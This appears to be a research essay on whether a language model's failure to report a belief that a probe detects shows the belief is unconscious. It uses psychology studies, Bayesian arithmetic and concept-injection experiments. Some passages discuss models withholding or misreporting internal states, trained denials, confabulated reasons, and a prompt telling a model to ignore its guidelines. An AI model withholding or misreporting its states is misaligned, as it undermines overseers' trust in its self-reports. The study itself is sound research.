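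Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, tested whether a different kind of interview would help. They repeated the experiment with 30 management and engineering students, again with three swaps each. After two of the swaps, the experimenter asked why the student had chosen the face, as in the original study. After the other, he returned the photograph face down and interviewed the student for 17 to 45 minutes before letting her turn it over. He asked her to return to the moment of choosing, picture the two faces, and describe what she had looked at first and what had happened next. He avoided asking why and did not suggest any answers.

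| | Ordinary question | Guided interview |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps in the analysis | 48 | 25 |
| Noticed on seeing the photograph again | 5 (10%) | 8 (32%) |
| Identified clearly and without prompting at the end | 4 (8%) | 9 (36%) |
| Identified later or less certainly | 7 (15%) | 3 (12%) |
| Detected in any of these ways | 16 (33%) | 20 (80%) |

(The paper elsewhere gives 46 and 24 swaps, a difference too small to matter here.) The students detected more swaps even though they had waited much longer. Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that without the interview, "the memory has not faded, it is simply not summoned up." This is plausible because students answering the ordinary question had the wrong face in front of them and could comment on it without remembering anything.

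The interviewer knew which photographs he had swapped, so he may have unintentionally encouraged participants to notice the swaps. Petitmengin and colleagues considered using a blind interviewer but wanted to stay close to the original procedure, and they argue that the interview was meant to help people remember. They checked the recordings for suggestive questions, though this would not catch every influence.

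Petitmengin and colleagues also conclude that the students' descriptions of how they chose were reliable. This goes beyond the evidence. Detecting a swap requires remembering which face one chose, but not how one chose it, and the experiment had no independent record of how the students chose. Petitmengin and colleagues suggest that one way to get such a record is to track people's eye movements and compare them with what people later say they looked at.

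### Attitudes that people could predict

Implicit attitudes are the closest human parallel to a probed belief, because psychologists measure them without asking people about them. They usually use the Implicit Association Test (IAT), in which a person sorts words and pictures as fast as she can with two keys. In one round, she presses the same key for pictures of one social group and for pleasant words, and in another she presses the same key for that group and for unpleasant words. If she is faster when the group is paired with pleasant words, her score indicates a more favourable automatic reaction to the group.

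IAT scores agree only weakly with what people say about the same groups. A 2005 meta-analysis by Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.24. Many psychologists and philosophers took the gap as a sign that people are unaware of their implicit attitudes. This reasoning has the same form as inferring that a language model has an unconscious belief because a probe detects a belief the model doesn't report.

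Some people may have had access to their attitudes and chosen not to report them. *Biased by our imaginings* describes a study in which Jason Nier compared IAT scores on race with answers to a questionnaire. The two were significantly related when participants believed that the researchers could accurately assess their attitudes. People have less reason to conceal an attitude they expect to be detected, so at least part of the gap between IAT scores and questionnaire answers was probably due to withholding.

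In 2014, Adam Hahn and colleagues asked people directly to predict how they would score on five upcoming IATs, each about a different social group. Across four studies, the predictions were surprisingly accurate, and it made no difference whether the researchers had described implicit attitudes as true attitudes or as associations learned from the culture. *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited* (Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn) combined 17 exact replications, all of which Hahn had run or closely supervised. The average correlation between a person's predictions and their own scores was 0.56 after correction. It was 0.61 in the laboratory and 0.37 online.

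These correlations are calculated across each person's five scores. Correlations between people are lower, and some researchers have taken this to mean that people are unaware of their biases. *Self-Awareness and Stereotypes* argues that correlations between people also depend on whether people know how their biases compare with everyone else's. Suppose a woman correctly ranks her own reactions to all five groups but calls a strong bias "slight" because she doesn't know how strong other people's biases are. Her predictions will match the pattern of her own scores but do badly in a comparison with other people.

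However, people could make accurate predictions without looking inward. They might know which groups most people react to unfavourably and assume that they react the same way. *Self-Awareness and Stereotypes* compares people's own predictions with those of randomly chosen others. People's own predictions were more accurate, so they used some information about themselves. But they could have worked out their scores from what they openly think about each group.

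*Awareness of implicit attitudes reexamined* tests this possibility with attitudes that people acquired during the experiment, which let the researchers make someone's implicit and explicit attitudes agree or differ. When the two agreed, people's predictions tracked the implicit attitude with a coefficient of 0.38. When they differed, the coefficient fell to 0.11, and the predictions mostly followed the explicit attitude. This is good evidence that some successful predictions rest on inference, but it is less clear how far it applies to attitudes that people have held for years and had many chances to notice.

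According to *A Patchier Picture Still*, Jules Holroyd holds that people know their implicit attitudes only by observing their own behavior, not by introspection. The paper objects that people cannot have observed how they will behave on a test they haven't taken. But they may have observed themselves in similar situations, so correctly predicting their behavior on the test doesn't rule out Holroyd's view.

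Asking people for a prediction can also change what they say afterwards. In six studies from Hahn and Gawronski's *Facing one's implicit biases*, people who had predicted their IAT scores then gave explicit reports closer to their implicit attitudes and were more willing to acknowledge that they were biased. They may have noticed reactions they had previously ignored, or changed their idea of what counts as a bias.

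Researchers were too quick to infer that people had no access to these attitudes. The attitudes seemed inaccessible when researchers asked "How do you feel about this group?", but people could at least partly predict them when asked "How will you react?" Researchers still disagree about whether people read these attitudes directly or work them out.

### Blindsight and cautious answers

With attitudes, it mattered what the question was about. Blindsight raises a problem that remains even when the question is about the right thing. In 1974, Lawrence Weiskrantz, Elizabeth Warrington and colleagues described D.B., a man who was blind in part of his visual field after surgeons removed some of his visual cortex. He said he saw nothing there. But when the researchers made him guess, he could point to lights in the blind area and tell some simple shapes apart, and his success surprised him.

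The usual interpretation is that D.B. had visual information he was not conscious of. John Campion and colleagues objected in 1983 that he might have had faint conscious vision but denied it because he set a cautious standard for saying he saw something, a standard that forced guesses don't depend on.

Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists use to study such decisions, makes the objection precise. Suppose that each trial produces an internal signal that varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1. Its average is 0 when there is no light and 1 when there is one. The person answers "yes" if the signal exceeds a threshold that she sets. Let H be the share of trials with a light on which she says "yes", and F the share of trials without one. Her sensitivity is

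d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. In this example d′ is 1, wherever she puts her threshold. In a forced-choice test, a light appears in one of two intervals and she has to say which. If she picks the interval with the stronger signal, she will be right with probability

Φ(d′/√2) ≈ 0.76

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The threshold plays no part in this.

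| Threshold for "yes" | Says "yes" when there is a light | Says "yes" when there is none | Correct in forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 76% |
| 2 | 16% | 2% | 76% |
| 3 | 2% | 0.1% | 76% |

Someone with the highest threshold almost never reports a light but picks the interval that contained it about three times in four. She could look like a blindsight patient even though she bases both answers on the same signal. Researchers can check for this by comparing her sensitivity in the two tasks, which a difference in caution alone should not change.

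In 1997, Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey compared forced-choice and yes-or-no tasks in a blindsight patient known as G.Y. His sensitivity was significantly higher in the forced-choice task, even after they allowed for his caution. People with normal vision showed no such difference when they looked at very faint targets. This counts against the idea that blindsight is normal faint vision with a cautious standard, though the evidence comes from one patient. Ian Phillips still argued in 2021 that blindsight is degraded conscious vision, and that patients are reluctant to describe it as seeing.

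### Two requirements for unconscious knowledge

In a 1994 review of research on unconscious learning, David Shanks and Mark St. John turned concerns of this kind into two general requirements, which they called the information criterion and the sensitivity criterion.

Under the information criterion, researchers must ask about the information that produces the behaviour. In a typical experiment on unconscious learning, people memorise strings of letters without knowing that the strings follow a complicated set of rules. Afterwards they can judge better than chance whether new strings follow the rules, but they cannot state the rules. They may have learned only that certain pairs of letters are common, and they may be able to report that. If so, their failure to state the rules is not evidence that they know them unconsciously, because they never learned them.

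An older dispute, which Nisbett and Wilson also discuss, involved the same problem. Experimenters in the 1950s said "good" or "uh-huh" whenever a participant said, for example, a plural noun. Participants then said more plural nouns, and early investigators reported that the participants were unaware of the influence. Later investigators found that participants could report the connection if questioned thoroughly enough. In 1961, Don Dulany showed that some had a different rule in mind, which was to keep naming things of the same kind. That rule also produces plural nouns, so a participant could be aware of the rule she was following even if she was wrong about the experimenter's.

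The sensitivity criterion requires a report measure that can detect the relevant conscious knowledge as well as the behavioural measure can. Faint or uncertain knowledge may be enough to change someone's forced choice, even if they leave it out of an open-ended answer. The fear of snakes in Valins and Ray's experiment could be such a case, because a small reduction in fear might bring someone a step closer to a boa without changing her fear rating.

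The two requirements raise different doubts about the human studies:

| Study | Behaviour | Question | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockings | Choosing the pair on the right | Did position affect your choice? | Information: people may have acted on how the pair looked |
| Implicit attitudes | Speed of sorting | How do you feel about this group? | Information: a considered opinion may differ from an automatic reaction |
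| Choice blindness | Choosing a face | Why did you choose this one? | Sensitivity: nobody asks whether it is the same face |
| Blindsight | Guessing correctly | Do you see anything? | Sensitivity: a cautious person says no |

Johansson and colleagues discuss the sensitivity criterion but decline to apply it. They accept that a forced-choice test would probably have revealed more detections, but they wanted to know what people notice in ordinary life, where nobody gives them the most sensitive test available. This is reasonable for their purpose, because choice blindness is a claim about what people fail to notice when they have no reason to be suspicious. A claim that something is inaccessible has to meet the stricter standard, because it implies that no suitable question would reveal it.

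Critics of the approach have pointed out that a test that meets the sensitivity criterion may be so sensitive that it also picks up unconscious knowledge. If D.B. guesses correctly, researchers can count the guess either as a report of what he saw or as behaviour that his report fails to match. The test can't settle which description is right, so researchers need further evidence that a person knows that she knows, such as greater confidence when she is correct.

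### Anatomy, memory and method

The split-brain case is strong because Gazzaniga and LeDoux had anatomical evidence that the snow scene had not reached P.S.'s speaking hemisphere. They did not have to infer this from his failure to mention it. There is no similar evidence for people with intact brains or for a language model in normal use. Blindsight also involves brain damage, but the damage alone doesn't show that the remaining visual information cannot reach speech.

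Choice blindness depends on human memory, because the participant has to recall a face she can no longer see while looking at a different one. A model that answers a follow-up question still has the earlier conversation in its input, so forgetting is a less likely explanation for what it leaves out. Ericsson and Simon's advice to ask while people still have the information in mind also rests on a theory of human short-term memory. Applying it to models requires separate evidence about what information they can use and when.

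Shanks and St. John's requirements are about method and don't depend on assumptions about brains, so researchers can also apply them to models. The same is true of Nisbett and Wilson's proposal to compare a self-report with what someone could have guessed without access to the person's mind.

This comparison matters more as questions become more specific. A vague question may miss what a person knows, but a specific one can suggest the answer. Asking students directly about Nisbett and Wilson's word pairs, for example, led some to report an influence that had probably not occurred. One safeguard is to ask the same question of people who never had the information. Here, that would have meant asking students who had not learned "ocean" and "moon" whether such a pair would have made them think of Tide. If they had said yes as often as the students who had learned the pair, those students' answers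 would not have been evidence that they could tell what had influenced them.

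## What silence is worth as evidence when self-reports may be made up

A model's silence about a probed belief is evidence that the belief is inaccessible only to the extent that the model would have reported the belief if it could access it. Psychologists have a similar problem with experiments that find no effect. Dienes (2014), in *Using Bayes to get the most out of non-significant results*, points out that such a result may count against a theory or may mean only that the data were too insensitive to tell. In *How Bayesian statistics are needed to determine whether mental states are unconscious* (2015), he writes that declaring a mental state unconscious often means asserting that some measure of conscious knowledge is zero. A test that fails to detect such knowledge doesn't establish that there is none. Dienes recommends Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the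 same result, and one is easy to calculate for a silent model.

### The basic calculation

Suppose a model represents p as true, and someone asks it a suitable question. The two hypotheses are that p is accessible to the process that produces the answer and that p is inaccessible to it. If p is accessible, the process consults it with probability r, the consultation rate, and the model then reports p. When the process doesn't consult p, it makes up an answer, which is p with probability g. If p is inaccessible, the process always makes up an answer, so the model says p with probability g.

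The model is silent when it makes up an answer other than p. So

P(silence | accessible) = (1 − r)(1 − g)

P(silence | inaccessible) = 1 − g

and dividing the second by the first gives

P(silence | inaccessible) / P(silence | accessible) = 1/(1 − r)

Silence multiplies the odds that p is inaccessible by this factor. The chance of a lucky invention, g, cancels out. A factor of 1 would leave the odds unchanged, and *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) notes that the closer such a ratio is to 1, the weaker the evidence.

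The table starts from even odds. The values of r are illustrative, not measurements.

| Consultation rate r | Factor in favour of inaccessibility | Probability that p is inaccessible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 91% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99% |

If the process consults accessible states nine times in ten, silence is good evidence that p is inaccessible. If it consults them only one time in five, silence raises the probability that p is inaccessible from 50% to just 56%. The result also depends on the starting odds. Someone who began by thinking p nine times as likely to be accessible as inaccessible would end up with only a 53% probability that it is inaccessible, even at the nine-in-ten rate.

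The calculation assumes that made-up answers don't depend on whether the belief is accessible, so g is the same under both hypotheses. This could be false because a state may cause the model to say a related word without the model having consulted that state. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, imagines stimulating neurons that drive a model to say "love" and asking what it is thinking about. The model might begin with "I am thinking about" because the question invites it, then add "love" because of the stimulation. If accessible beliefs affect answers in this way more often than inaccessible ones, silence is somewhat stronger evidence than the formula suggests.

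Combining silences from repeated questions requires a second kind of independence, in which each question gives the model a new chance to use the belief. With r = 0.2, ten such silences would together give a factor of about 9. But Gemma's 1,000 answers about the Volvo B58 all came from one wording of the question. If that wording leads the model straight to BMW, all 1,000 answers fail to mention Volvo Buses for the same reason, and together they provide little more evidence than a single answer.

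### Withholding and trained denials

So far a model that consults p always reports it. Suppose instead that it withholds p in a fraction c of those cases. Then

P(silence | accessible) = rc + (1 − r)(1 − g)

With r = 0.9, g = 0.1 and c = 0.2, the probability of silence if p is accessible is 0.18 + 0.09 = 0.27. The probability of silence if p is inaccessible is still 0.9, so the factor falls from 10 to 3.3, and the probability that p is inaccessible falls from 91% to 77%. More reliable consultation would help only a little, since even with r = 1 the factor would be (1 − g)/c = 4.5.

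Silence can even be evidence of access, if c is greater than 1 − g. A model that imitates people would usually affirm that it has feelings, whether or not it had consulted any internal state. If g is 0.9 for such a statement, r is again 0.9, and the model withholds the statement half the time (c = 0.5), silence leaves only an 18% probability that the state is inaccessible, because a model making up its answer would probably have said yes.

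But training may also have changed the made-up answers. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, counted the phrase "as an AI language model" in the texts used to train two families of small open models. The phrase did not occur in the Pile, a large text collection assembled before chatbot transcripts were widely available, and it occurred 0.28 times per billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in Dolma, a later collection. It occurred roughly 2,400 to 2,900 times per billion tokens in the much smaller set of example dialogues that developers used to turn one of the models into an assistant. Šekrst concludes that a trained denial is no better evidence than a trained affirmation.

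A model can produce a denial learned in this way without drawing on any state, so the denial needn't be withholding. In the calculation it counts as an invention. It makes g small for whatever the model denies, and if the question reliably triggers the denial, r is small too, so silence provides almost no evidence.

Researchers can look for signs that a model is withholding something. *Don't Ask* (2026) describes work by Kaiser and Enderby on models that deny being sentient. Classifiers trained on the models' activations gave no clear evidence that the denials were untruthful. This result would be expected if the denials were stock answers or if the classifiers had missed something.

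### What a report of p is worth

The same model also gives the value of a report. If the model does say p, and there is no withholding, the factor in favour of access is

P(report | accessible) / P(report | inaccessible) = (r + (1 − r)g) / g

Here g matters a great deal. The table again starts from even odds, with the resulting probability of access in brackets.

| | Likely invention (g = 0.9) | Less likely (g = 0.1) | Unlikely (g = 0.01) |
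|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.9 | 1.1 (52%) | 9.1 (90%) | 90 (99%) |
| r = 0.2 | 1.02 (51%) | 2.8 (74%) | 21 (95%) |

A correct report of something unlikely is good evidence even if the process that produced it rarely consults the belief, whereas a correct report of something plausible is weak evidence even if the process nearly always does. A model's silences can therefore be almost worthless as evidence while some of its reports are strong evidence. Withholding also weakens reports less than silences. With the numbers used earlier, it cuts the factor for a report from 9.1 to 7.3.

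*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) applies this reasoning to consciousness, arguing that human-like introspective language is strong evidence of consciousness only if such language would be much less likely without it. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) similarly concludes from several experiments that it is often hard to establish introspection from accurate answers alone. Nisbett and Wilson's stockbrokers, who could name the indicators they relied on, are a human example.

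The value of g can vary greatly from one statement to the next. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) added the activation pattern for a concept to two large open models (concept injection). They told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. One of the models, Qwen3 235B, detected an injection but named the wrong concept 4,733 times. Of those wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", and the next most common was "dog", at 6%. A correct report of "apple" from this model would therefore be very weak evidence that it had identified the concept, while a correct report of "xylophones" would be hard to explain as a stock guess.

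A correct report could still come from something other than the model consulting its state. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before Qwen began to answer, Qwen detected injections about as often as before but mentioned the right concept much less often, at least for injections into later layers. They infer that the injected pattern produced the correct names by steering the model's words. Estimating g therefore requires knowing both what a model says when the state is absent and how often the state would show up in the answer without any consultation.

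Injection experiments also show how much evidence a "yes" or a "no" provides in practice, because researchers know whether they injected anything. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports such tests on Gemma 3 27B, and *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) reports them on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The hypotheses here are that there was or was not an injection, rather than that a known state is or is not accessible, but the arithmetic is the same. The last two columns are calculated from the reported rates.

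| Model | "Yes" with injection | "Yes" without | Factor for "yes" | Factor for "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma before assistant training | about 40% | 42.3% | about 1 | about 1 |
| Gemma after it | 10.8% | 0% | very large | 1.1 |
| The same, with refusals suppressed | 63.8% | 7.3% | 8.7 | 2.6 |
| Qwen, plain prompt | 0.3% | 0.2% | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Qwen, prompt with an added document | 39.9% | 0.8% | 50 | 1.7 |

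Before assistant training, Gemma said yes about equally often with and without an injection, so its reports were no evidence of whether there had been one. After training, a "yes" was strong evidence of an injection, but a "no" was still very weak evidence against one. Even in the most favourable of these conditions, a "no" made it only 2.6 times as likely that there had been no injection.

### When the model has read about it

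A model may easily guess something that sounds unlikely if it has read about it. *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023) mentions Schneider and Turner's test for consciousness, in which a system has to describe features of consciousness, and stresses that developers must not have trained the system on those features. Comșa and Shanahan chose to ask about sampling temperature partly because people have no such setting, so a model can't answer by imitating human introspection. More ordinary facts are easy to learn from training. As Lindsey notes, a model may accurately call itself a transformer-based language model without having inspected its architecture.

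Published research on models also makes their correct self-reports weaker evidence. A 2025 paper reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers by combining a rough total with a separately computed last digit. Before then, it would have been very surprising for a model to describe its own addition this way. A model trained on later text might be repeating the paper. If, for example, this raises g from 0.01 to 0.5, with r = 0.2, the factor for a correct report drops from 21 to 1.2.

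Models may still tend to describe the school method when asked how they add. *How I stopped being sure LLMs are just making up their internal experience*, an essay that discusses Claude Sonnet 4.5, reports that the latest Claude models at the time still claimed to carry the one. The essay doesn't trace how those models added.

A model can also learn to say that it doesn't know its own workings. When the essay's author questioned one of Sonnet 4.5's claims during a discussion of confabulation, the model immediately conceded that it had been confabulating. This may have been true, but it was also an obvious thing to say in that discussion. Replies such as "I have no access to that" sound more candid than confident explanations, but they need the same scrutiny.

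Reading about introspection can make a model's reports more informative. The document in the last row of the table explained how a model could use information from earlier in a conversation, and it included the abstract of Lindsey's paper on introspection. It increased Qwen's "yes" answers mainly when there had been an injection. A poetic text about attention made "yes" more likely even without an injection. With that text in the prompt, the model gave "yes" a probability of 47% when there had been no injection, and an injection lowered the probability. So when a model has read about a state, one has to check whether the reading makes it report the state more often when the state is absent.

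*Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (2023) warned that biases from training data might resist its proposed remedies. Experimenters can reduce the problem by creating a state at random, so that nobody could have written about it beforehand. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, describe an experiment in which Plunkett and colleagues did this by training models to give randomly chosen weights to different features in a classification task. The models then reported those weights accurately.

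### Whether a made-up answer shows that access was missing

One reply to the calculation is that a confabulation is stronger evidence than silence, because a model with access to the truth would have no reason to make something up. The split-brain patient P.S. seems to support this, because he talked about cleaning out a chicken shed when his speaking hemisphere had never received the snow scene.

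The argument is partly right. If researchers can show that an answer was invented, they have ruled out withholding. In the earlier example, this would raise the factor from 3.3 back to 10. But showing invention can't raise the factor above 1/(1 − r), because a model may also invent an answer when it has an accessible belief but fails to consult it. With r = 0.2, the probability that the belief is inaccessible is still only 56% after confabulation is proven. The argument works only if models usually consult what they can access, and there are reasons to doubt that they do.

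A stock answer can replace a true one that the model could have given. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected a concept while Qwen processed the first part of a conversation, then removed it before asking about the injection. They also applied the model's final step, which turns activations into word probabilities, to its earlier layers. In layers 58 to 62 of 64, the probability of "yes" came close to 100% after an injection. It then fell sharply in the last two or three layers, and with the plain prompt the model almost always answered no.

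When the researchers stopped describing the injection and asked only whether some concept seemed particularly salient, the model's accuracy rose from 50% to 68% without any added document. With meaningless filler text in the prompt, it reached 84%. The filler can't have taught the model anything about introspection, so the model must already have had usable information when it answered no without the filler.

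Injection also changed the model's answers to some factual questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, so part of the effect may reflect general uncertainty. In Llama 3.3 70B, the explanatory document lowered accuracy from 75% to 38%. The results show that a "no" can depend on the prompt, but they don't identify a prompt that works for every model.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes in more detail how a model can answer "No" by default. The study found "gate" features in Gemma's later layers that promote "No" unless features in earlier layers, which respond to an injection, suppress them. On this account, the model says "No" until there is enough evidence against it. When the researchers removed a direction associated with refusals from the model's activations, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%. The model could therefore have been withholding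 information when it originally stayed silent, since training may have taught it to deny having thoughts. But whether the model withheld the information or never consulted it, calling the information inaccessible would often have been wrong.

Stock answers also tend to come before correct ones. In Qwen3 235B, Lederman and Mahowald found that wrong guesses such as "apple" appeared about 12 words into a response, while correct answers took 15 to 43 words on average, depending on the injection layer. This support is weaker because they attribute the correct answers to continued steering, but it suggests that a short answer may capture a default that a longer one would have replaced.

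A model can even use real information about its internal states and make things up in the same reply. In one of Lindsey's experiments, the researchers made Claude Opus 4.1 appear to have answered a question with the unrelated word "bread". Claude normally called this an accident, but when they injected the concept of bread into its activations from before the word, it sometimes said it had meant to give that answer. *How I stopped being sure LLMs are just making up their internal experience* points out that the model then gave a nonsensical reason for having thought of bread. It had used information about what it had apparently meant to say, but had made up the reason.

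### Running a method and representing it

Because of this difference between "what" and "why", we can't infer the consultation rate for beliefs about buses from the addition case. Haiku misreported a process, whereas a probed belief is content, and a model might be bad at describing its methods but good at stating what it takes to be true.

The model may also have no hidden belief about its method. A pocket calculator adds in binary but contains no statement that it does so. Similarly, a model can estimate a total and work out the last digit without representing that it is estimating. Singh and colleagues make this distinction with two kinds of computer program. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. A language model always uses its activations, but it may or may not also have descriptions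 of them that it can act on.

In the addition graph, one feature represents "the sum is near 92". This is information about the sum, and perhaps a candidate for a belief. "I am estimating the sum" would be information about the model. The features that Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues describe for 36 + 59 represent numbers and operations on them, and none represents the model's own method. So if p is "I estimate the total and work out the last digit separately", the inference to an unconscious belief fails at its first step. Haiku gave a false account of its method, but it may have had no true account that it failed to express.

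This reply doesn't apply to the Volvo case, where the probe was trained to find information about which answer is correct. It also doesn't show that all reports of process are unreliable. The models that Plunkett and colleagues trained reported the weights they used in their decisions, which is information about process. Singh and colleagues add that these reports may have come from stored knowledge, without the models monitoring the decision as it happened. If so, the models could give accurate reports because they represented the weights as well as using them.

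But an accurate report doesn't always require such a representation. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of an activation passes a threshold. Its reports could be reliable and would depend causally on the alteration, but the rule doesn't monitor the state as such. Whether that counts as access depends on how demanding one's notion of self-knowledge is. Even such a simple mechanism matters for a claim that p is inaccessible to self-report, because it would give the model a way to report p.

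### "Is p true?" and "Do you believe p?"

If a model worked out what it believes by thinking about the world, as people may do when asked what they believe the capital of Nicaragua is, it could report its beliefs without examining its internal states.

"Is p true?" is a question about the world, so a false answer doesn't suggest that the model made up an account of itself. The model's tendency to confabulate about its own workings is therefore a poor reason to dismiss its silence on such a question. The model may treat "Do you believe p?" as the same question, but it may also respond with whatever training has taught it to say about itself.

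Šekrst asked a small assistant model whether it was conscious, and it said no 23 times out of 25. When she required a one-word answer without hedging, it said no 15 times and yes 9 times. When she told it to ignore its guidelines, it said yes 19 times. The model has about a billion parameters, and much larger ones may behave differently. Developers also have particular reason to train a model's answers about consciousness. Still, answers that change so much with the wording can't all be reports of the same state.

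Suppose r is 0.9 for "Is p true?" and 0.2 for "Do you believe p?". Silence then counts eight times as heavily on the question about the world as on the question about the model. But a high r for the first question is also an assumption. Common associations can keep a model from giving a true answer, as they may have done with BMW.

Direct questions can also fail to reveal what a model has learned, even when its other behaviour reflects it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Song and colleagues that compared models' judgments of whether sentences were grammatical with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's judgments didn't track its own probabilities any better than they tracked other models' probabilities. The questions were about the sentences and didn't mention the model, but the answers still didn't reflect what that particular model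 had learned.

Another risk is that asking a model about itself can change its state. *Don't Ask* reports that asking a model to rate its own state displaced the state a probe had measured. If so, a model might fail to report a state because it was no longer in that state by the time it answered. The calculation leaves out this possibility because it assumes that p is present under both hypotheses.

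Relying on "Is p true?" also has a drawback. If a model represents p in some sense but that representation has no influence on its answer, the failure counts partly against the model believing p at all. By contrast, a model that fails a question about its own beliefs could still have an ordinary belief that it doesn't know it has.

### If no self-report consults anything

According to the most general argument, language models never consult their internal states when they talk about themselves. All their beliefs would then be inaccessible to self-report, so every belief that guides a model's behaviour would be unconscious by the definition used so far, and the word would no longer distinguish one belief from another. *The Algorithmic Unconscious* (2026) comes close to this position. It describes an unconscious produced by the architecture of these systems, which it calls "structurally opaque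 to itself".

Calling a person's belief "unconscious" is useful because people can easily report most of their beliefs. A businesswoman who avoids her accountant can report thousands of her beliefs, so her failure to admit that her firm is in trouble stands out. If she couldn't report any beliefs, we would learn about her ability to report from her silence about the firm, but very little about that particular belief.

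The premise is probably too strong for language models. If answering "Is p true?" counts as reporting a belief, then models report many beliefs, and what they represent as true helps produce those reports. It is more plausible for reports that require a model to represent its own states. Lindsey found that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named injected concepts about 20% of the time under the best conditions. Singh and colleagues reply that such results may show only that a model can tell when something is unusual. In their own experiments, open models often confused injections with prompts that pushed them towards a concept. This evidence doesn't settle how far models can monitor their own states, so it is useful to have a definition of unconscious belief that would still apply if they can't.

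One response is to call beliefs unconscious only in systems with a working reporting process. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) suggests a standard that could serve here. Under this standard, a process counts as introspection if it gives information about a system's internal states more reliably than any process that an outsider with no special knowledge could use with the same amount of computation. A model would have to meet this standard for some of its beliefs before anyone called its other beliefs unconscious. If it never did, its beliefs would be neither conscious nor unconscious in this sense.

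This also avoids the awkward conclusion that all of a dog's beliefs are unconscious merely because it can't report them. Lindsey notes that some animals may be able to introspect even if they can't put anything into words. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) raises a similar difficulty about human implicit attitudes, which typically can't be expressed in language. It is hard to tell conscious but inexpressible attitudes from inaccessible ones.

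Another response is to call a belief unconscious only relative to a way of reporting. A belief might be inaccessible when a model answers questions about itself but accessible when the model ranks options or writes out its reasoning, much as P.S. could spell with letter tiles an answer that he didn't give aloud. This describes what experiments test. The drawback is that a belief would no longer be simply conscious or unconscious, and a researcher could produce an "unconscious" belief by choosing a narrow enough form of report.

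One could also replace reportability with a test of how widely a belief affects what a model does. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ask whether an observer can predict a model's answers to new prompts from a single hidden variable, inferred from the model's outputs and interpreted as its degree of belief. They conclude that highly capable models are usefully described as having beliefs. They did not aim to separate conscious beliefs from unconscious ones, but a similar method could distinguish beliefs that inform many kinds of answer from beliefs that inform only a few. Such a test would not depend on the model describing itself. However, it would change what "unconscious" means, because a belief that shaped everything a model did except its self-reports would no longer count as unconscious.

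When a probe indicates a belief that a model doesn't report, it is better to call the belief unconscious only if the model has a working reporting process. This keeps the term connected to what a system can say about itself, and it makes explicit the condition for using silence as evidence. The process has to work for reports of the same kind as the missing one. Detecting injected concepts doesn't show that a model would report what it believes about a bus.

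## First check: whether the probe has found a belief

A model can only report beliefs that it has. When a probe's reading differs from the model's answer, the model may have a hidden belief or be unsure, or the probe may have learned to detect something other than truth.

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to sort such disagreements. They tested GPT2-XL and GPT-J, both small and old by now, on yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), science exam questions (SciQ) and true or false claims (CREAK). For each item, they compared the answer to which the model gave the higher probability with the answer a probe rated more likely to be correct. For example, when asked whether Sting is a police officer, a model might give "yes" a probability of 0.70 while the probe rates "no" as more likely to be correct. The table shows the percentage of items each method got right.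 The last column gives the accuracy of a weighted average of the two methods' probabilities, with a tuned weight, where this improved on the probe.

| Model and dataset | Model's answer | Probe | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, BoolQ | 61.8 | 62.9 | no gain |
| GPT-J, BoolQ | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| GPT2-XL, SciQ | 76.1 | 78.8 | 79.7 |
| GPT-J, SciQ | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| GPT2-XL, CREAK | 51.1 | 63.5 | no gain |
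| GPT-J, CREAK | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

Liu and colleagues distinguished three classes of disagreement:

- Confabulation: the model confidently gives a wrong answer and the probe is unsure.
- Deception: the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right.
- Heterogeneity: the model and the probe do better on different questions.

They use "confabulation" to mean a mistake about the world rather than an invented account of the model's own reasoning, and their use of "deception" doesn't imply an intention to deceive.

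Only CREAK produced many cases of "deception", and the probe also made many errors on that dataset. On BoolQ and SciQ, the model was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration: their confidence more closely matched how often they were right. A probe that gives the right answer a probability of 55% counts as correct, but that is weak evidence that the model has a belief it is withholding.

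The probes had also trained on many examples of each task, while the models had seen none. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question-and-answer pairs, its answers beat the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but trailed it by 1.7 on BoolQ. Their original prompt had worked worst on CREAK, the dataset with the most apparent deception. The models had answered at about chance, and the researchers suspected that a better prompt would change the results there.

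### What later studies found

Later work suggests that some of the gap is real. Gekhman and colleagues ranked answers to the same question, so a general shift in confidence would not change the ranking. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) also cites a study by Calderon and colleagues that found frontier models are limited more by recalling facts than by encoding them.

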